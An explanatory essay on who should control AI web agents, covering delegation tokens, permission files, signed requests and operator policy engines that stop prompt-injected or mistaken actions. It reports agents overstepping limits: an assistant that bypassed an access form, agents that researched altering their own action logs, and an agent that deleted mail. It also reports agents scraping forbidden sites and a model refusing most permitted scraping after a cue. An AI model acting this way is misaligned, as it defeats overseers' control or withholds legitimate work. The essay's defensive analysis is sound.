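Much of this fight was about whether Perplexity should tell Amazon when an agent was using an account. Amazon wanted to know, but Perplexity had an obvious reason not to say, since Amazon would have blocked the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a website to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the specific action.

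Their design extends two existing standards. OAuth 2.0 is what lets someone give a calendar app access to a calendar without handing over a password. OpenID Connect adds proof of who the person is. Suppose a customer called Maya wants an agent to buy her one pair of headphones from a particular shop, for at most $80 including delivery, by midnight on Friday. A purchase built on these ideas could go like this:

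1. Maya logs in with a service that can vouch for her, such as her email provider or the shop itself. This proves who the user is.
2. The agent presents its own identifier, which tells the shop which AI system it is dealing with. It can also carry information about the agent's abilities and known weaknesses.
3. Maya approves a delegation token, a digital permission slip. It names her and the agent, and it states the item, the shop, the $80 cap and the Friday deadline. A cryptographic signature ties it to her identity and makes any later alteration detectable.
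4. The agent places an order and shows the token. The shop checks the signature, checks that this is the agent the token names, and compares the order with the limits.
5. If Maya changes her mind on Wednesday, she revokes the token. The shop has to check with whoever issued it that it is still valid, because otherwise it would go on accepting the token until Friday.

South and colleagues contrast this with typing a card number into the agent's instructions and telling it to stick to a budget. That leaves the budget at the mercy of the model, which may make a mistake or fall for a prompt injection. With a token, the shop can refuse an order over $80 whatever the model does. Its refusal is only as good as the limits in the token, however:

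| What the agent tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| One pair for $74 on Thursday | The shop accepts the order |
| One pair for $85 on Thursday | The shop refuses, because the price is over the cap |
| One pair for $74 on Saturday | The shop refuses, because the token has expired |
| A second pair for $74 on Thursday | The shop refuses only if it keeps count of what the agent has already bought |
| One pair for $79 that Maya will hate | The shop accepts the order |

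A second pair is harder to prevent. If Maya lets the agent choose among several shops, each may see a valid token and a price under $80, but none can see the others' orders, so she could end up with a pair from every shop. Someone who sees all the payments has to keep the total, so the payment company is a natural place to enforce this limit.

Payment protocols for agents use similar ideas. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is built around signed permissions called mandates. In the announced version, a user who is present signs a "cart mandate" for the exact items and price. A user who won't be there signs an "intent mandate" in advance, which lets the agent buy once conditions such as a price limit and a time limit are met. Maya's token is closest to an intent mandate. A cart mandate would protect her from the ugly headphones, but she would have to check the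 order herself, and she may have wanted an agent so that she wouldn't have to.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released in the same month, focuses more on restricting the payment itself. The agent gives the shop a payment token instead of the card number. The token works only for that seller and only up to a set amount, which limits what anyone can charge. A careful user would want this limit as well as a signed mandate, which is mainly evidence of what the user agreed to if there is a dispute later.

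None of these designs requires a website to let an agent in. A token that proves Maya sent the agent also proves that it is an agent, which makes it easier to block. South and colleagues offer a way to prove who sent an agent, and Zhang and Xu propose a rule that sites must accept that proof. Without such a rule, a company in Perplexity's position gains little from identifying its agents honestly.

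### What a user can't consent to

A customer who sends an agent to buy headphones is mostly risking their own money. But an agent with access to an inbox or a social media account again affects friends who never agreed to its use. For example, South and colleagues suggest using an agent to search a user's social media account for information about friends and help draft an email.

Outsiders can lose out even when no private information is involved. Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued the company RMG. As he understands the facts, ticket brokers used RMG's software to grab scarce event tickets. The brokers may be happy with what the software does, but other fans miss out on tickets because of it.

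Users could always read or copy their friends' messages without an agent, as supporters of user control can point out, but an agent can go through years of messages in minutes and may pass what it reads to another company. Comet's screenshots go to Perplexity's servers, along with anything about other people on the page. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for separate parts of life, so that an agent can't use work documents to fill in a personal form. This would stop some leaks, but the friend would still have no say. Zhang and Xu take the more defensible position that the right doesn't cover exposing third parties' data beyond the authorized task. Accepting this limit weakens the case for user control only slightly for shopping, but considerably for email and social media.

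Users may also not understand what they are granting, as with the Gmail permission that covers sending as well as filing. Even users who read the settings can be misled. Two Comet users sued Perplexity on November 27, 2026, alleging that the browser sent the company the full address of every page they visited after they had switched off access to their browsing history. According to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*, they say this happened even when they hadn't opened the assistant. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports that one of them used Comet for banking and the other to research a child custody case. No court has ruled on the claims, but if they are true, these users made a clear choice about their own data and it had no effect.

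Users' poor understanding of what they let an agent do doesn't justify letting the website choose for them. Amazon's case against agents rests partly on its customers having agreed to its conditions of use, which most of them have probably never read. If poor understanding undermines the consent people give to an agent, it also undermines the consent they give to a shop. A better remedy is to ask for permissions that people can understand. "One pair of headphones, at most $80, by Friday" is much easier to understand than a general power to shop. South and colleagues also want software to translate a user's plain-language instructions into access rules that people can audit. The translation could go wrong, but the user would have a chance to catch the mistake before the agent starts.

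The hardest objection to answer is that an agent may serve its maker rather than its user. The Ninth Circuit treated Comet's assistant as the user's tool, but unlike most tools, it takes step-by-step instructions from the company that made it. Meta has partnerships for Muse with Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy, Mint reports, but not with Amazon. Meta may therefore have a reason to steer shoppers towards some stores and away from others. That doesn't show that it does, but a shopper would struggle to tell.

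The best reply is that a shop's own assistant has the same conflict of interest, probably to a greater degree. A customer who can choose among several agents, including some with no stake in the sale, is better off than one who can use only Amazon's. This is a good argument for making websites allow competing agents, but a weaker one for expecting competition to keep those agents loyal. People change agents only when they notice something wrong, and Maya never sees the cheaper headphones that her agent left out.

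## The case for letting websites decide

Supporters of website control argue that a site's owner should set the terms for automated visitors. A customer who sends an agent to an online shop sees only one agent and one order, while the shop's owner has to deal with every agent that visits, pays for the computers that answer them, and holds the data of all the other customers. Supporters can hold this view without thinking that agents are bad, because a visit by software can cost a site more than a visit by a person and earn it less.

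Of the burdens AI agents place on websites, load is the easiest to measure. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) set up two websites, asked commercial AI services questions about the pages, and logged every request. OpenAI's and Anthropic's services typically fetched a page once per question, while xAI's sent a median of six requests. xAI's service downloaded a 2 MB page in full several times but used only the first half megabyte. When the test server reported a temporary fault and asked for a ten-second pause, no service waited and then tried again. A single question adds little load, but Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many sites, saw page fetches triggered by questions to AI assistants grow more than fifteenfold during 2025.

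Scale also matters for fraud and abuse. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, point out that one automated form submission may be fine, but hundreds per second would overwhelm a server. Bulk bookings, fake reviews and unsolicited messages can likewise look harmless when each account is viewed alone, and usually only the site can see that a thousand accounts are doing the same thing. The site also has obligations to the people whose posts and messages a visiting agent reads.

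Many sites give their pages away and earn money from the people who visit, and agents could reduce that income. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for paid access by agents, cites a study in which Google users clicked an ordinary search result in 15% of visits when no AI summary appeared, but in only 8% when one did. They clicked a source cited in the summary in only 1%. These figures are approximate, because the researchers had to re-run old searches to work out who had seen a summary, and they concern search pages rather than agents. But an agent that reads a page and reports back would presumably send the publisher even fewer visitors. Marro and colleagues, who want sites to welcome agents, concede that even well-behaved automation can reduce the revenue of a site that depends on advertising.

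A publisher also loses control of pages it has already served. Chen and colleagues changed their test pages and asked the same services again. OpenAI's answers began to reflect the changes after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's could stay out of date for a day or more. All three services reuse one stored copy for many customers. So a newspaper that corrects a false claim about someone can't be sure that readers of AI answers will see the correction that day. A publisher that charges for each fetch may also get paid only once for answers to many people.

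### robots.txt

The mildest way to set terms is a text file called robots.txt. Site owners have used it since 1994 to tell crawlers, programs that fetch pages in bulk (for instance, to build a search index), which parts of a site they should stay out of. Its rules can apply to a named crawler or to all crawlers. Almost every large site has a robots.txt file. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) found that only 77 of 1,895 of the world's most visited websites lacked one.

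Robots.txt works tolerably well for crawlers, which only read, but not for software that fills in forms and spends money. Marro and colleagues give the example of a travel site whose owner would let an agent check whether seats are available, but not pay for a booking without a person's approval. The owner can't express that rule in robots.txt. Some owners add a line that sets a delay between requests, but not every crawler supports it.

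Developers also disagree about whether robots.txt applies to agents. Chen and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that its rules "may not apply" when a user's request triggers the fetch. Anthropic says its bots respect the file in that case too. An agent fetches a page for one person, as a browser does, but hands it to software, as a crawler does, so both positions are defensible.

Many sites also state their prohibitions outside robots.txt. Of the sites in ScrapeBench, 1,626 forbid scraping, the automated collection of their content, but 1,024 of those do so only in their terms of service. An agent that checked only robots.txt would wrongly conclude that it was allowed to scrape nearly two-thirds of the sites that forbid it.

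### A permission file for agents

In January 2026, Marro and colleagues proposed a file called agent-permissions.json to fill the gap. It covers what an agent may do on a page, and leaves the later use of the content to other standards. An agent first looks for a link to the file in the page it has opened. If it finds none, it tries a fixed location on the site, `/.well-known/agent-permissions.json`. The file can contain five fields:

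- `metadata` gives the version of the format and the date of the last update.
- `strict` sets the default. If it is true, an agent may do only what a rule allows.
- `resource_rules` pairs a type of action, such as clicking or submitting a form, with the part of the page it applies to. Optional modifiers limit how often or at what hours an agent may act, or require a person to confirm.
- `action_guidelines` holds rules in ordinary language, such as a ban on unsolicited messages to other users.
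- `api` lists interfaces built for software, which an agent should use instead of the page where it can.

A shop that wants agents to search its catalogue, but wants a person to confirm each purchase, could publish this:

```json
{
  "metadata": {
    "schema_version": "1.0.0",
    "last_updated": "2026-11-02T09:00:00Z"
  },
  "strict": true,
  "resource_rules": [
    { "verb": "read_content", "selector": "*", "allowed": true },
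    { "verb": "follow_link", "selector": "*", "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 30, "window_seconds": 60 } } },
    { "verb": "set_input_value", "selector": "#search input", "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#search", "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 60 } } },
    { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#buy", "allowed": true,
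      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
  ]
}
```

An agent that obeys this file can read any page and can follow up to 30 links and run up to ten searches a minute. It can press the buy button once a person has confirmed. It can't post a review, because no rule allows that. If the owner had set `strict` to false, the agent could have posted reviews and perhaps reached the checkout without using the buy button.

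The harness can apply these rules without relying on the model to recall them. The *Agent Permissions Python Library*, from LAS-WG, the working group behind the proposal, lets a harness check each planned click against the file before the click reaches the page. The ordinary-language guidelines are weaker because they go to the model as text, and Marro and colleagues warn that a hostile site could use them for prompt injection.

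The shop in the example would still have two problems. The format's rate limit applies to each running agent, so a thousand agents could together run 10,000 searches a minute without breaking the rule. The shop also receives no proof that a person confirmed the purchase, so it has to trust whoever runs the agent.

Shops may not face these problems for a while. In March 2026 the project's page, LAS-WG's *agent-permissions.json*, still called the standard a work in progress and listed no releases. The page requires a `strict` field that the paper doesn't mention. Marro and colleagues built the library and a tool that generates the file for site owners, but name no website or commercial agent that has adopted the standard.

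### Signed requests

A site that wants to treat agents differently from people, or one agent differently from another, has to recognise them. Most agents that identify themselves do it with a user-agent string, which anyone can copy. xAI's service sent the strings of ordinary Mac browsers in the tests by Chen and colleagues. Web Bot Auth is a project at the IETF, a body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, to replace this self-description with a cryptographic signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, who work at Cloudflare and Google, describe how it works:

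1. The agent's provider creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers at least the name of the site it is contacting and the address of the public key, along with the times at which the signature starts and expires.
3. The site, or a company that filters its traffic, gets the public key from that address and checks the signature.
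4. If the signature is valid, the site can apply its policy for that address. It might admit the agent, slow it down or block it.

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the message. It doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether any user authorized the request. Linking the agent to a responsible person therefore requires another identifier. A provider with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and start again at a new one.

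The minimum signature also doesn't cover the page requested or the contents of a form, so anyone who intercepts it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours, and they let providers sign more of the request to limit what a thief could do. The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key. The provider can remove the key from its published list, but each site will keep accepting it until the site next refreshes its copy of the list.

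The draft became an official document of the IETF's working group on September 1, 2026, but it isn't a finished standard yet. The group had meant to submit its specifications for approval by April 30, according to *web-bot-auth*, a personal blog's guide to the protocol. The guide also reports that Cloudflare already checks such signatures. Most web requests are still unsigned, and Meunier and Major warn site owners not to infer anything from a missing signature, because an unsigned request may come from a person, a harmless program or an attacker.

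### Blocking and challenges

An owner can also refuse a request, slow it down, or present a CAPTCHA. These measures can stop an agent that would ignore a published rule. About 30% of the sites in ScrapeBench used outside protection that kept the researchers' software from fetching anything, including the terms of service that the sites tell agents to obey.

Some of this blocking happens without the site's owner choosing it. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), an assessment of how ready online shops are for agents, one large network's default setting for new domains blocks anything it identifies as an agent from pages with advertisements.

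Blocking works badly on agents that look like people. Chen and colleagues checked 100 of xAI's requests by hand and found that only 38 came from hosting companies, so a site that blocked data centres would have missed most of them. Agents that drive a real browser are even harder to spot. *Stop fighting bots. Make them citizens*, an essay in favour of personal agents, calls their traffic "technically indistinguishable" from a person's. That is probably too strong for an agent a site can watch for weeks, but a single visit may well give the site no evidence that the visitor is an agent.

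### Do crawlers and agents obey published rules?

If most agents obeyed published rules, sites would have much less need to block them. The evidence on whether they do is mixed, and compliance looks worse when the rules are written in prose.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tracked how bots responded to increasingly strict versions of robots.txt. Under a complete ban, a compliant bot fetches only robots.txt itself, so the researchers could count any other page a bot fetched as a violation. Bots complied less as the rules got stricter. But AI assistants and AI search crawlers complied more than the researchers expected, and almost as much as the most compliant group, the crawlers that help site owners improve their search rankings.

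Some large developers look worse in the newer measurements by Chen and colleagues, taken from September to November 2026. Anthropic's service had read robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests, but OpenAI's never requested the file. The researchers saw no request for it from xAI's service either, though that service disguises itself as a browser, so they might not have recognized one. The researchers' own robots.txt allowed every visitor, so they never saw a service break a ban. They inferred that a service that doesn't read the rules doesn't follow them. That inference is fairly safe for OpenAI, which has said as much, but less certain for xAI.

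Reading the rules doesn't guarantee much anyway. Imperial and colleagues gave agents built on six models a tool for fetching pages and told each to "scrape the landing page" of every site in their sample. An agent complied if it left a site that forbids scraping alone. With no mention of rules, compliance was near zero for five of the models and 11% for Grok. The researchers then varied the instructions:

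| Who did the task | Complied when given links to the rules | Complied when given the full text and a legal warning | Complied when told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.2 | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
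| Human participants | 57.3% | 65.1% | Not tested |

When told to ignore the rules, Claude refused to scrape 99.7% of the sites that prohibit scraping, but it also refused 98.5% of the sites that don't, so it was reacting to the instruction rather than the rules. When the rules weren't mentioned, people declined to scrape 48.9% of the sites that forbid it and 38.9% of those that don't, which looks more like general caution than respect for the sites' terms.

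Some models could tell the two kinds of site apart when shown the rules. With the rules pasted in and no legal warning, Gemini refused to scrape 75.2% of the forbidden sites and only 1.5% of the others. Given links to the rules, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 82.8% of the time, but still scraped most of the sites. The researchers examined 1,260 violations, and the agent had given a reason in 535 of them. In about 70% of those 535, it had found nothing against scraping in robots.txt and then disregarded the terms of service.

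This is a decent argument for putting a site's rules in one place that software can read, and for having the harness apply them. Ordinary users won't paste a contract into every request, so Imperial and colleagues suggest the law might require developers to do something equivalent. But the test probably overstates how much agents defy site owners. Fetching one landing page is about the mildest breach possible. The researchers also counted a site as forbidding scraping if its robots.txt banned a named AI crawler, but an owner who bans a crawler that gathers training data may not object to an agent fetching one page for one person.

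Deliberate evasion is a separate problem from unclear rules. In August 2025, as *terms.txt* recounts, Cloudflare reported that Perplexity was using undeclared user agents and rotating through different networks to fetch pages from sites that had banned its declared crawler. Cloudflare sells protection against such crawling, so it isn't a neutral source. If its account is right, clearer rules would have made no difference, because Perplexity was evading a rule that was already clear.

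### Rivals, disabled users and small agent makers

The most serious objection to website control is that a large platform can cite security when it wants to keep out a competitor. Outsiders would struggle to tell, because a platform can't explain its fraud checks in full without helping fraudsters. Amazon had a security argument in its dispute with Perplexity, but it also had its own assistant to protect. *Stop fighting bots* adds that large sites have spent years tuning their pages to human psychology, and that a price marked in red won't sway an agent that can look up the price history. So an agent can threaten a platform's income without threatening its security. A business may reasonably defend its income, but customers should be able to tell whether it is doing that or protecting security.

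Website control could also entrench agents that are already big. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) describes an earlier study of more than 7,500 websites, whose robots.txt files admitted well-known search crawlers more often, roughly in line with their market share. That study predates AI crawlers, but site owners who favour names they recognise would also put new agents at a disadvantage. Signed requests help a little, because a small company can publish a key without first making a deal with every site, but site owners still have no particular reason to admit an agent from an address they don't recognise.

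According to *terms.txt*, Cloudflare frames the choice for small websites as allowing AI training or losing discoverability. The right to refuse is of little use to a site that depends on being found, so in practice letting websites decide gives the choice mostly to large ones.

Disabled people may lose the most from indiscriminate blocking. Marro and colleagues warn that CAPTCHAs and blanket bans also stop accessibility tools. If someone relies on an agent to fill in a form because they can't use a mouse or read the screen, telling them to do it by hand amounts to turning them away. A site could admit known accessibility tools by their signed addresses, so users wouldn't have to disclose a disability. But the site has to choose to do this, and a default block makes it easy never to consider it.

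One reply to all three complaints is to give agents a standard interface to each site. *Dangerously Skip Permissions*, an essay on agent security, argues that agents which scrape ordinary pages are exposed to every attacker who can post a comment. An interface that delivered only the site's own text would protect the agent's user, and the site could charge for it. Cloudflare already lets sites charge recognised crawlers per page, which probably helps a newspaper more than a permission file would. However, the essay does not cover interactive tasks such as shopping. The site's owner also chooses what the interface includes, and could leave out whatever makes comparison easy.

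A duty of non-discrimination would go further by letting the site write the rules of conduct but requiring it to apply them equally to every agent, including its own. Zhang and Xu's certified delegation is a version of this. Published permission files would make the duty easier to enforce, because a court could compare the rules with the list of agents the site had blocked. A platform could still write a neutral-sounding rule that only its own assistant can meet, such as a requirement to use an interface designed around that assistant. Even with this loophole, control subject to such a duty seems the most defensible form of website control for large platforms that compete with the agents they exclude. The duty would be excessive for a small forum run by volunteers, who have no time to assess agents and no market power to abuse.

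Published rules also bind only those willing to follow them. Marro and colleagues accept this, but reply that if honest agents identify themselves and comply, sites can concentrate their blocking on the rest. This works only if honest agents get something in return, because an owner who blocks every declared agent gives others a reason not to identify themselves.

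## The case for limits built in by the operator

The operator controls the agent's harness, credentials and network connection, so it can stop an action before a request reaches a website, whereas the website can screen only the requests it receives. Supporters of operator control therefore want the operator to set the important limits in ordinary software that the model can't override. They don't object to training models to behave well, but they don't want the safety of anyone's money or email to depend on whether that training worked.

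The experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this view. Their agent deleted mail after a summary left out the user's condition. If the harness had held every delete call until the user agreed, the omission would not have mattered. Such a check is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same request in the same circumstances, which a language model does not guarantee. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that a deterministic policy layer was among the most repeated requests from companies and researchers advising the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on securing agents.

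### How a permission check works

When the model proposes a tool call, the harness first passes it to a separate program, often called a policy engine. This program checks the call's action, target, amount and context, such as how much the agent has already spent that day, against the operator's rules. It then allows the call, refuses it or sends it to a person.

The policy engine has to get its facts from records that the model can't alter. If it accepts the model's output as proof that a manager has approved a payment, the check adds nothing. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a workflow in which a source can answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a draft may leave the organisation. Such a short answer leaves little room for abuse, but it still determines whether confidential data gets out, so it must come from someone entitled to give it.

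Suppose a building firm runs an agent that handles suppliers' invoices, which arrive by email. The finance manager might write these rules:

| Action | Allowed | Sent to a person | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Invoice mailbox, purchase orders, supplier list | Never | Everything else, including payroll |
| Draft a payment | The supplier is on the list | The supplier is new | The firm has already paid this invoice |
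| Pay | The account matches the supplier list, the invoice matches a purchase order, the amount is at most $2,000, and the day's total stays within $10,000 | The account matches, but the payment fails one of the other tests | The account doesn't match the list, or the firm has already paid this invoice |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Never | Always, and the person phones the supplier on the number already on file | Never |
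| Delete an invoice or email | Never | Never | Always, though the agent may archive it |

A timber merchant sends an invoice for $640, and the model proposes to pay it. The policy engine finds the account on the supplier list, a purchase order for $640 and no earlier payment of this invoice. The firm has already paid out $3,100 that day, so this payment would bring the total to $3,740. The policy engine allows the payment without anyone at the firm having to do anything.

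Next, someone posing as the same merchant emails to say that it has changed banks and to request $1,850 to a new account. The model treats the email as genuine and proposes the payment. The policy engine blocks it because the account isn't the one on the list, so it doesn't have to detect the fraud. The model then proposes updating the list, and that request goes to the finance manager, who phones the merchant and learns that it hasn't changed banks.

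The last invoice is a genuine one for $5,400 from a crane hire company. It matches a purchase order but exceeds the $2,000 limit, so it waits until the finance manager approves it the next day.

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of what could happen without such rules. A team in a hurry gives a procurement agent an existing service account (an account meant for software rather than a person) with broad permissions. While running a routine that corrects data, the agent changes suppliers' bank details, and the finance system approves the changes automatically. Reusing an account to meet a deadline is a plausible mistake.

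The building firm's rules also limit how much it can lose. Someone who took complete control of the model could make it pay only listed suppliers, only for invoices that match existing orders, and no more than $10,000 a day without a person's approval. That is still a lot for a small firm to lose, but a thief would have to be one of its suppliers to get any of it.

All of this assumes that the agent has no other way to reach the bank. Zhou and Zhang state the general condition as α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧. P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and E is everything those controls let the agent do. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, so that "a transfer to account 4471" becomes "a payment to the timber merchant". The condition holds if the policy permits everything the agent could do. It fails if the agent can open a file containing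 a bank credential good for any transfer up to $50,000, even if the policy engine never makes a mistake.

### Different limits for different actions

An operator doesn't have to choose between a free agent and a supervised one. It can sort actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and then decide how independently the agent may perform each kind. In this scheme, writing covers changes that the agent can undo by itself, while deleting covers removals that at best require a backup to reverse. Independence runs from level 0 to level 4:

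- At level 0, a person does the work.
- At level 1, the agent makes a suggestion and a person acts on it.
- At level 2, the agent acts after a person approves.
- At level 3, the agent acts alone within set limits and passes exceptions to a person.
- At level 4, the agent acts alone and a person checks the records afterwards.

The invoice agent could have a different level for each class:

| Class | Example | Level | Reason |
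|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Open an invoice | 4 | It changes nothing, and the agent can't open payroll |
| Write | Draft a payment or archive an email | 3 | The agent can undo it |
| Send | Query a charge with a supplier | 2 | Nobody can take back an email |
| Spend | Pay an invoice | 3 up to $2,000, 2 above that | A small mistake is affordable |
| Delete | Remove an invoice for good | 0 | The firm rarely needs it |

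An operator can't set an action's level by its class alone. Changing a supplier's bank details counts as writing, since anyone can restore the old account number in seconds. But the entry determines where later payments go, and the firm may never get that money back, so the change belongs at level 1 or 2.

Levels can change over time. An operator can make an action safer by making it reversible, as the building firm did when it gave the agent an archive command instead of a delete command. It can also raise a level after months of good work, and let the higher level lapse unless someone renews it. But a good record is weaker evidence for an agent that reads messages from strangers, because a fraudster may try something the agent has never seen.

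### Sandboxes, allowlists and credentials

The building firm could run its agent in a container, a sandbox that holds the invoices and none of the firm's other files. Every outgoing connection would pass through a gateway with an allowlist of permitted destinations. The list could contain only the mail server, the accounting system and the policy engine. The bank needn't be on it, because the policy engine can forward approved payments itself. If the firm also discards the container after each batch of invoices, nothing an attacker plants there survives until the next batch. US government guidance of October 2026 on training and testing agents recommends single-use infrastructure and strict allowlists of this kind, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

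An allowlist limits which sites an agent can connect to, but not what it sends them. An agent can put a supplier's account number in the web address it requests from a permitted site, and anyone who can read that site's logs can then see the number. A coding agent usually needs a public package registry on its list, which opens another route for data to leave. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, discusses both problems in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026).

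Thakker also separates two questions about credentials that people often run together: how long a credential works, and whether the agent ever holds it. The strongest arrangements, in his view, use a proxy that stands between the agent and the service:

1. The agent sends its request without a credential.
2. The proxy verifies which agent is asking.
3. The proxy obtains a credential that covers only this call and soon expires.
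4. The proxy attaches the credential as the request leaves, so the agent never sees it.

The short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential, and the proxy prevents the agent from leaking one. But Thakker has seen operators weaken this arrangement in several ways. Some give the agent a short-lived token but store it alongside the refresh token used to obtain new ones. A proxy on the same machine as the agent may only move the secret from one exposed place to another. If many agents share one credential behind the proxy, the logs can't show which of them acted.

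A proxy that attaches credentials to every request becomes a "confused deputy", a trusted program that an attacker can trick into using its powers for them. The attacker never sees the credentials but can still get everything they protect. The proxy therefore needs the same kinds of limits as the agent, including its own list of permitted destinations.

### Passing on less authority

An agent that works for several people can let one of them do things that person isn't allowed to do. Suppose the building firm's site foreman may draft payments but not make them, while the invoice agent may do both. If the agent pays whenever the foreman asks, the foreman can make payments despite the firm's limit. For such cases, Help Net Security reports Thakker's rule that each request carries two identities, the agent's and the person's, and the agent may do only what both are allowed to do. Under this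 rule, the agent could draft a payment for the foreman but not make it.

Agents can overstep in this way without any attacker. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of a workplace assistant whose job was to file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and a deadline was close, the assistant skipped the request form and tried to grant the access itself. The article proposes a safer design in which the user confirms one request for one dashboard, and the system records a permission for that request alone. The permission expires if unused, and a different dashboard or a higher level of access requires a new confirmation.

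The same principle applies when one agent hands work to another. If the invoice agent needs a German invoice translated, it can give a translation agent permission to read that one file for ten minutes. Zhou and Zhang describe tokens whose cryptography prevents anyone who later receives them from widening the permission. If the translation agent brings in a third agent, that agent can read at most that file, and only until the original ten minutes run out.

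Narrowing each agent's permission doesn't protect a limit that several agents share, so a user who authorized one purchase could end up with two. The remedy Zhou and Zhang describe is to check the remaining amount and reserve part of it in one indivisible step. If the building firm has $1,000 left of its $10,000 for the day and two agents each want to pay $900, the first reserves $900 and the second can't, because only $100 is left.

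Retries need similar care, because if the bank doesn't answer, the agent can't tell whether it has paid. Ordinary software would repeat the request with the same identifier so that the bank could recognise the duplicate. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may change its plan instead. It could split the payment in two or switch to another tool, and the second attempt would then look like a new request. The building firm can catch the duplicate by checking the invoice number, provided it also records payments whose outcome it doesn't yet know.

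### NIST's design tenets

On October 27, 2026, NIST published ten tenets for systems that manage agents' identities and permissions, in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), which Harold Booth wrote with three co-authors. They grew out of a concept paper that drew more than 600 responses. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they cover both companies and consumers, and together they require the following:

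- Each agent has an identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for, and others can trace it back to whoever launched it. The building firm's records would show that the invoice agent made a payment, where a borrowed password would show the finance manager.
- Its access is minimal and temporary, and the operator can revoke it. The agent can't open payroll, and its permission to pay lasts for one payment.
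- People become involved as the stakes rise, as with the crane invoice.
- What the agent may do stays separate from what it decides to try. The model can propose a payment to any account it likes, but the rules are in a different program.
- The system records the agent's actions in a way that exposes tampering and that the agent can't change. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face are a good reason for this requirement, since some of them researched how to alter the records of what they had done.

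To stop a confused deputy, NIST combines four tenets: delegation, least privilege, separation of policy from the agent, and deterministic access decisions. The forged bank email shows why one isn't enough. The agent making the payment may have its own identity, act properly for the finance manager, and stay within its spending limit. Only a fixed rule about which accounts can be paid, kept where the model can't change it, stops the payment.

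According to Biometric Update, NIST holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient". NIST accepts that current standards and technology can't yet fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide with worked examples, which will probably help a small firm more than the tenets will.

Current practice falls well short of the tenets. NIST's *Back to the Future*, the August post that began the series, describes people giving agents their own passwords and operators leaving keys unprotected in settings files and logs. It argues that most of the remedies are old, and that operators are reintroducing weaknesses security specialists have spent decades trying to remove.

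### Progent and CaMeL

Progent is one of many systems researchers have built to enforce limits on agents. As Zhou and Zhang explain in their November 2026 survey, it checks each proposed tool call and its details against a policy, as the building firm's policy engine does. Any expansion of the policy requires approval, so an agent can't loosen its own limits after a refusal.

CaMeL addresses acceptable actions that use planted information, which such checks can miss. It separates planning a task from processing data. A program called an interpreter carries out the plan step by step, records where each piece of information came from, and checks the policy when the agent calls a tool.

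For example, the finance manager might ask the agent to pay the timber merchant's latest invoice and send a receipt. On CaMeL's principle, the plan would come from that request alone: find the invoice, pay it, send a receipt. A hidden instruction in the invoice to forward the supplier list to a stranger couldn't add a step to the plan. The invoice could still give a false address for the receipt, but the interpreter records that the address came from the invoice and not from the supplier list, and a policy can forbid sending mail to an address from that source.

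This separation is awkward when the agent is supposed to follow instructions it finds along the way. A manager may want an agent to work through a to-do list that other people add to. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing such instructions in advance, but only for a limited set of actions. This would make the agent somewhat more flexible, but it would also give anyone who could edit the list some control over the agent.

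Other systems come with mathematical proofs. LLMbda has machine-checked proofs that limit how much a change in protected information can affect what an outsider sees. Bounded Agents keeps a record of each session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. Its proof assumes that the operator has chosen adequate restrictions and that the system decides on one action at a time. A proof can rule out whole classes of failure that tests might miss, but it applies to a real product only if the product meets the proof's assumptions.

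Zhou and Zhang compare these systems by what each one controls and what it depends on. That comparison helps an operator see where a system could break. It doesn't measure how many attacks each system stops or how many ordinary tasks it leaves unfinished, and an operator would need both figures to choose well. Zhou and Zhang also want tests to examine which unauthorized actions remained possible, as well as how the agent behaved. An agent that never misused its bank credential during a test may have had no reason to.

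### What restrictions cost

Every rule that stops bad actions will probably stop some good ones too. If a pump fails on a Saturday and the only shop with the part is not on the supplier list, the building firm's agent can't buy the part, though an employee with a company card could.

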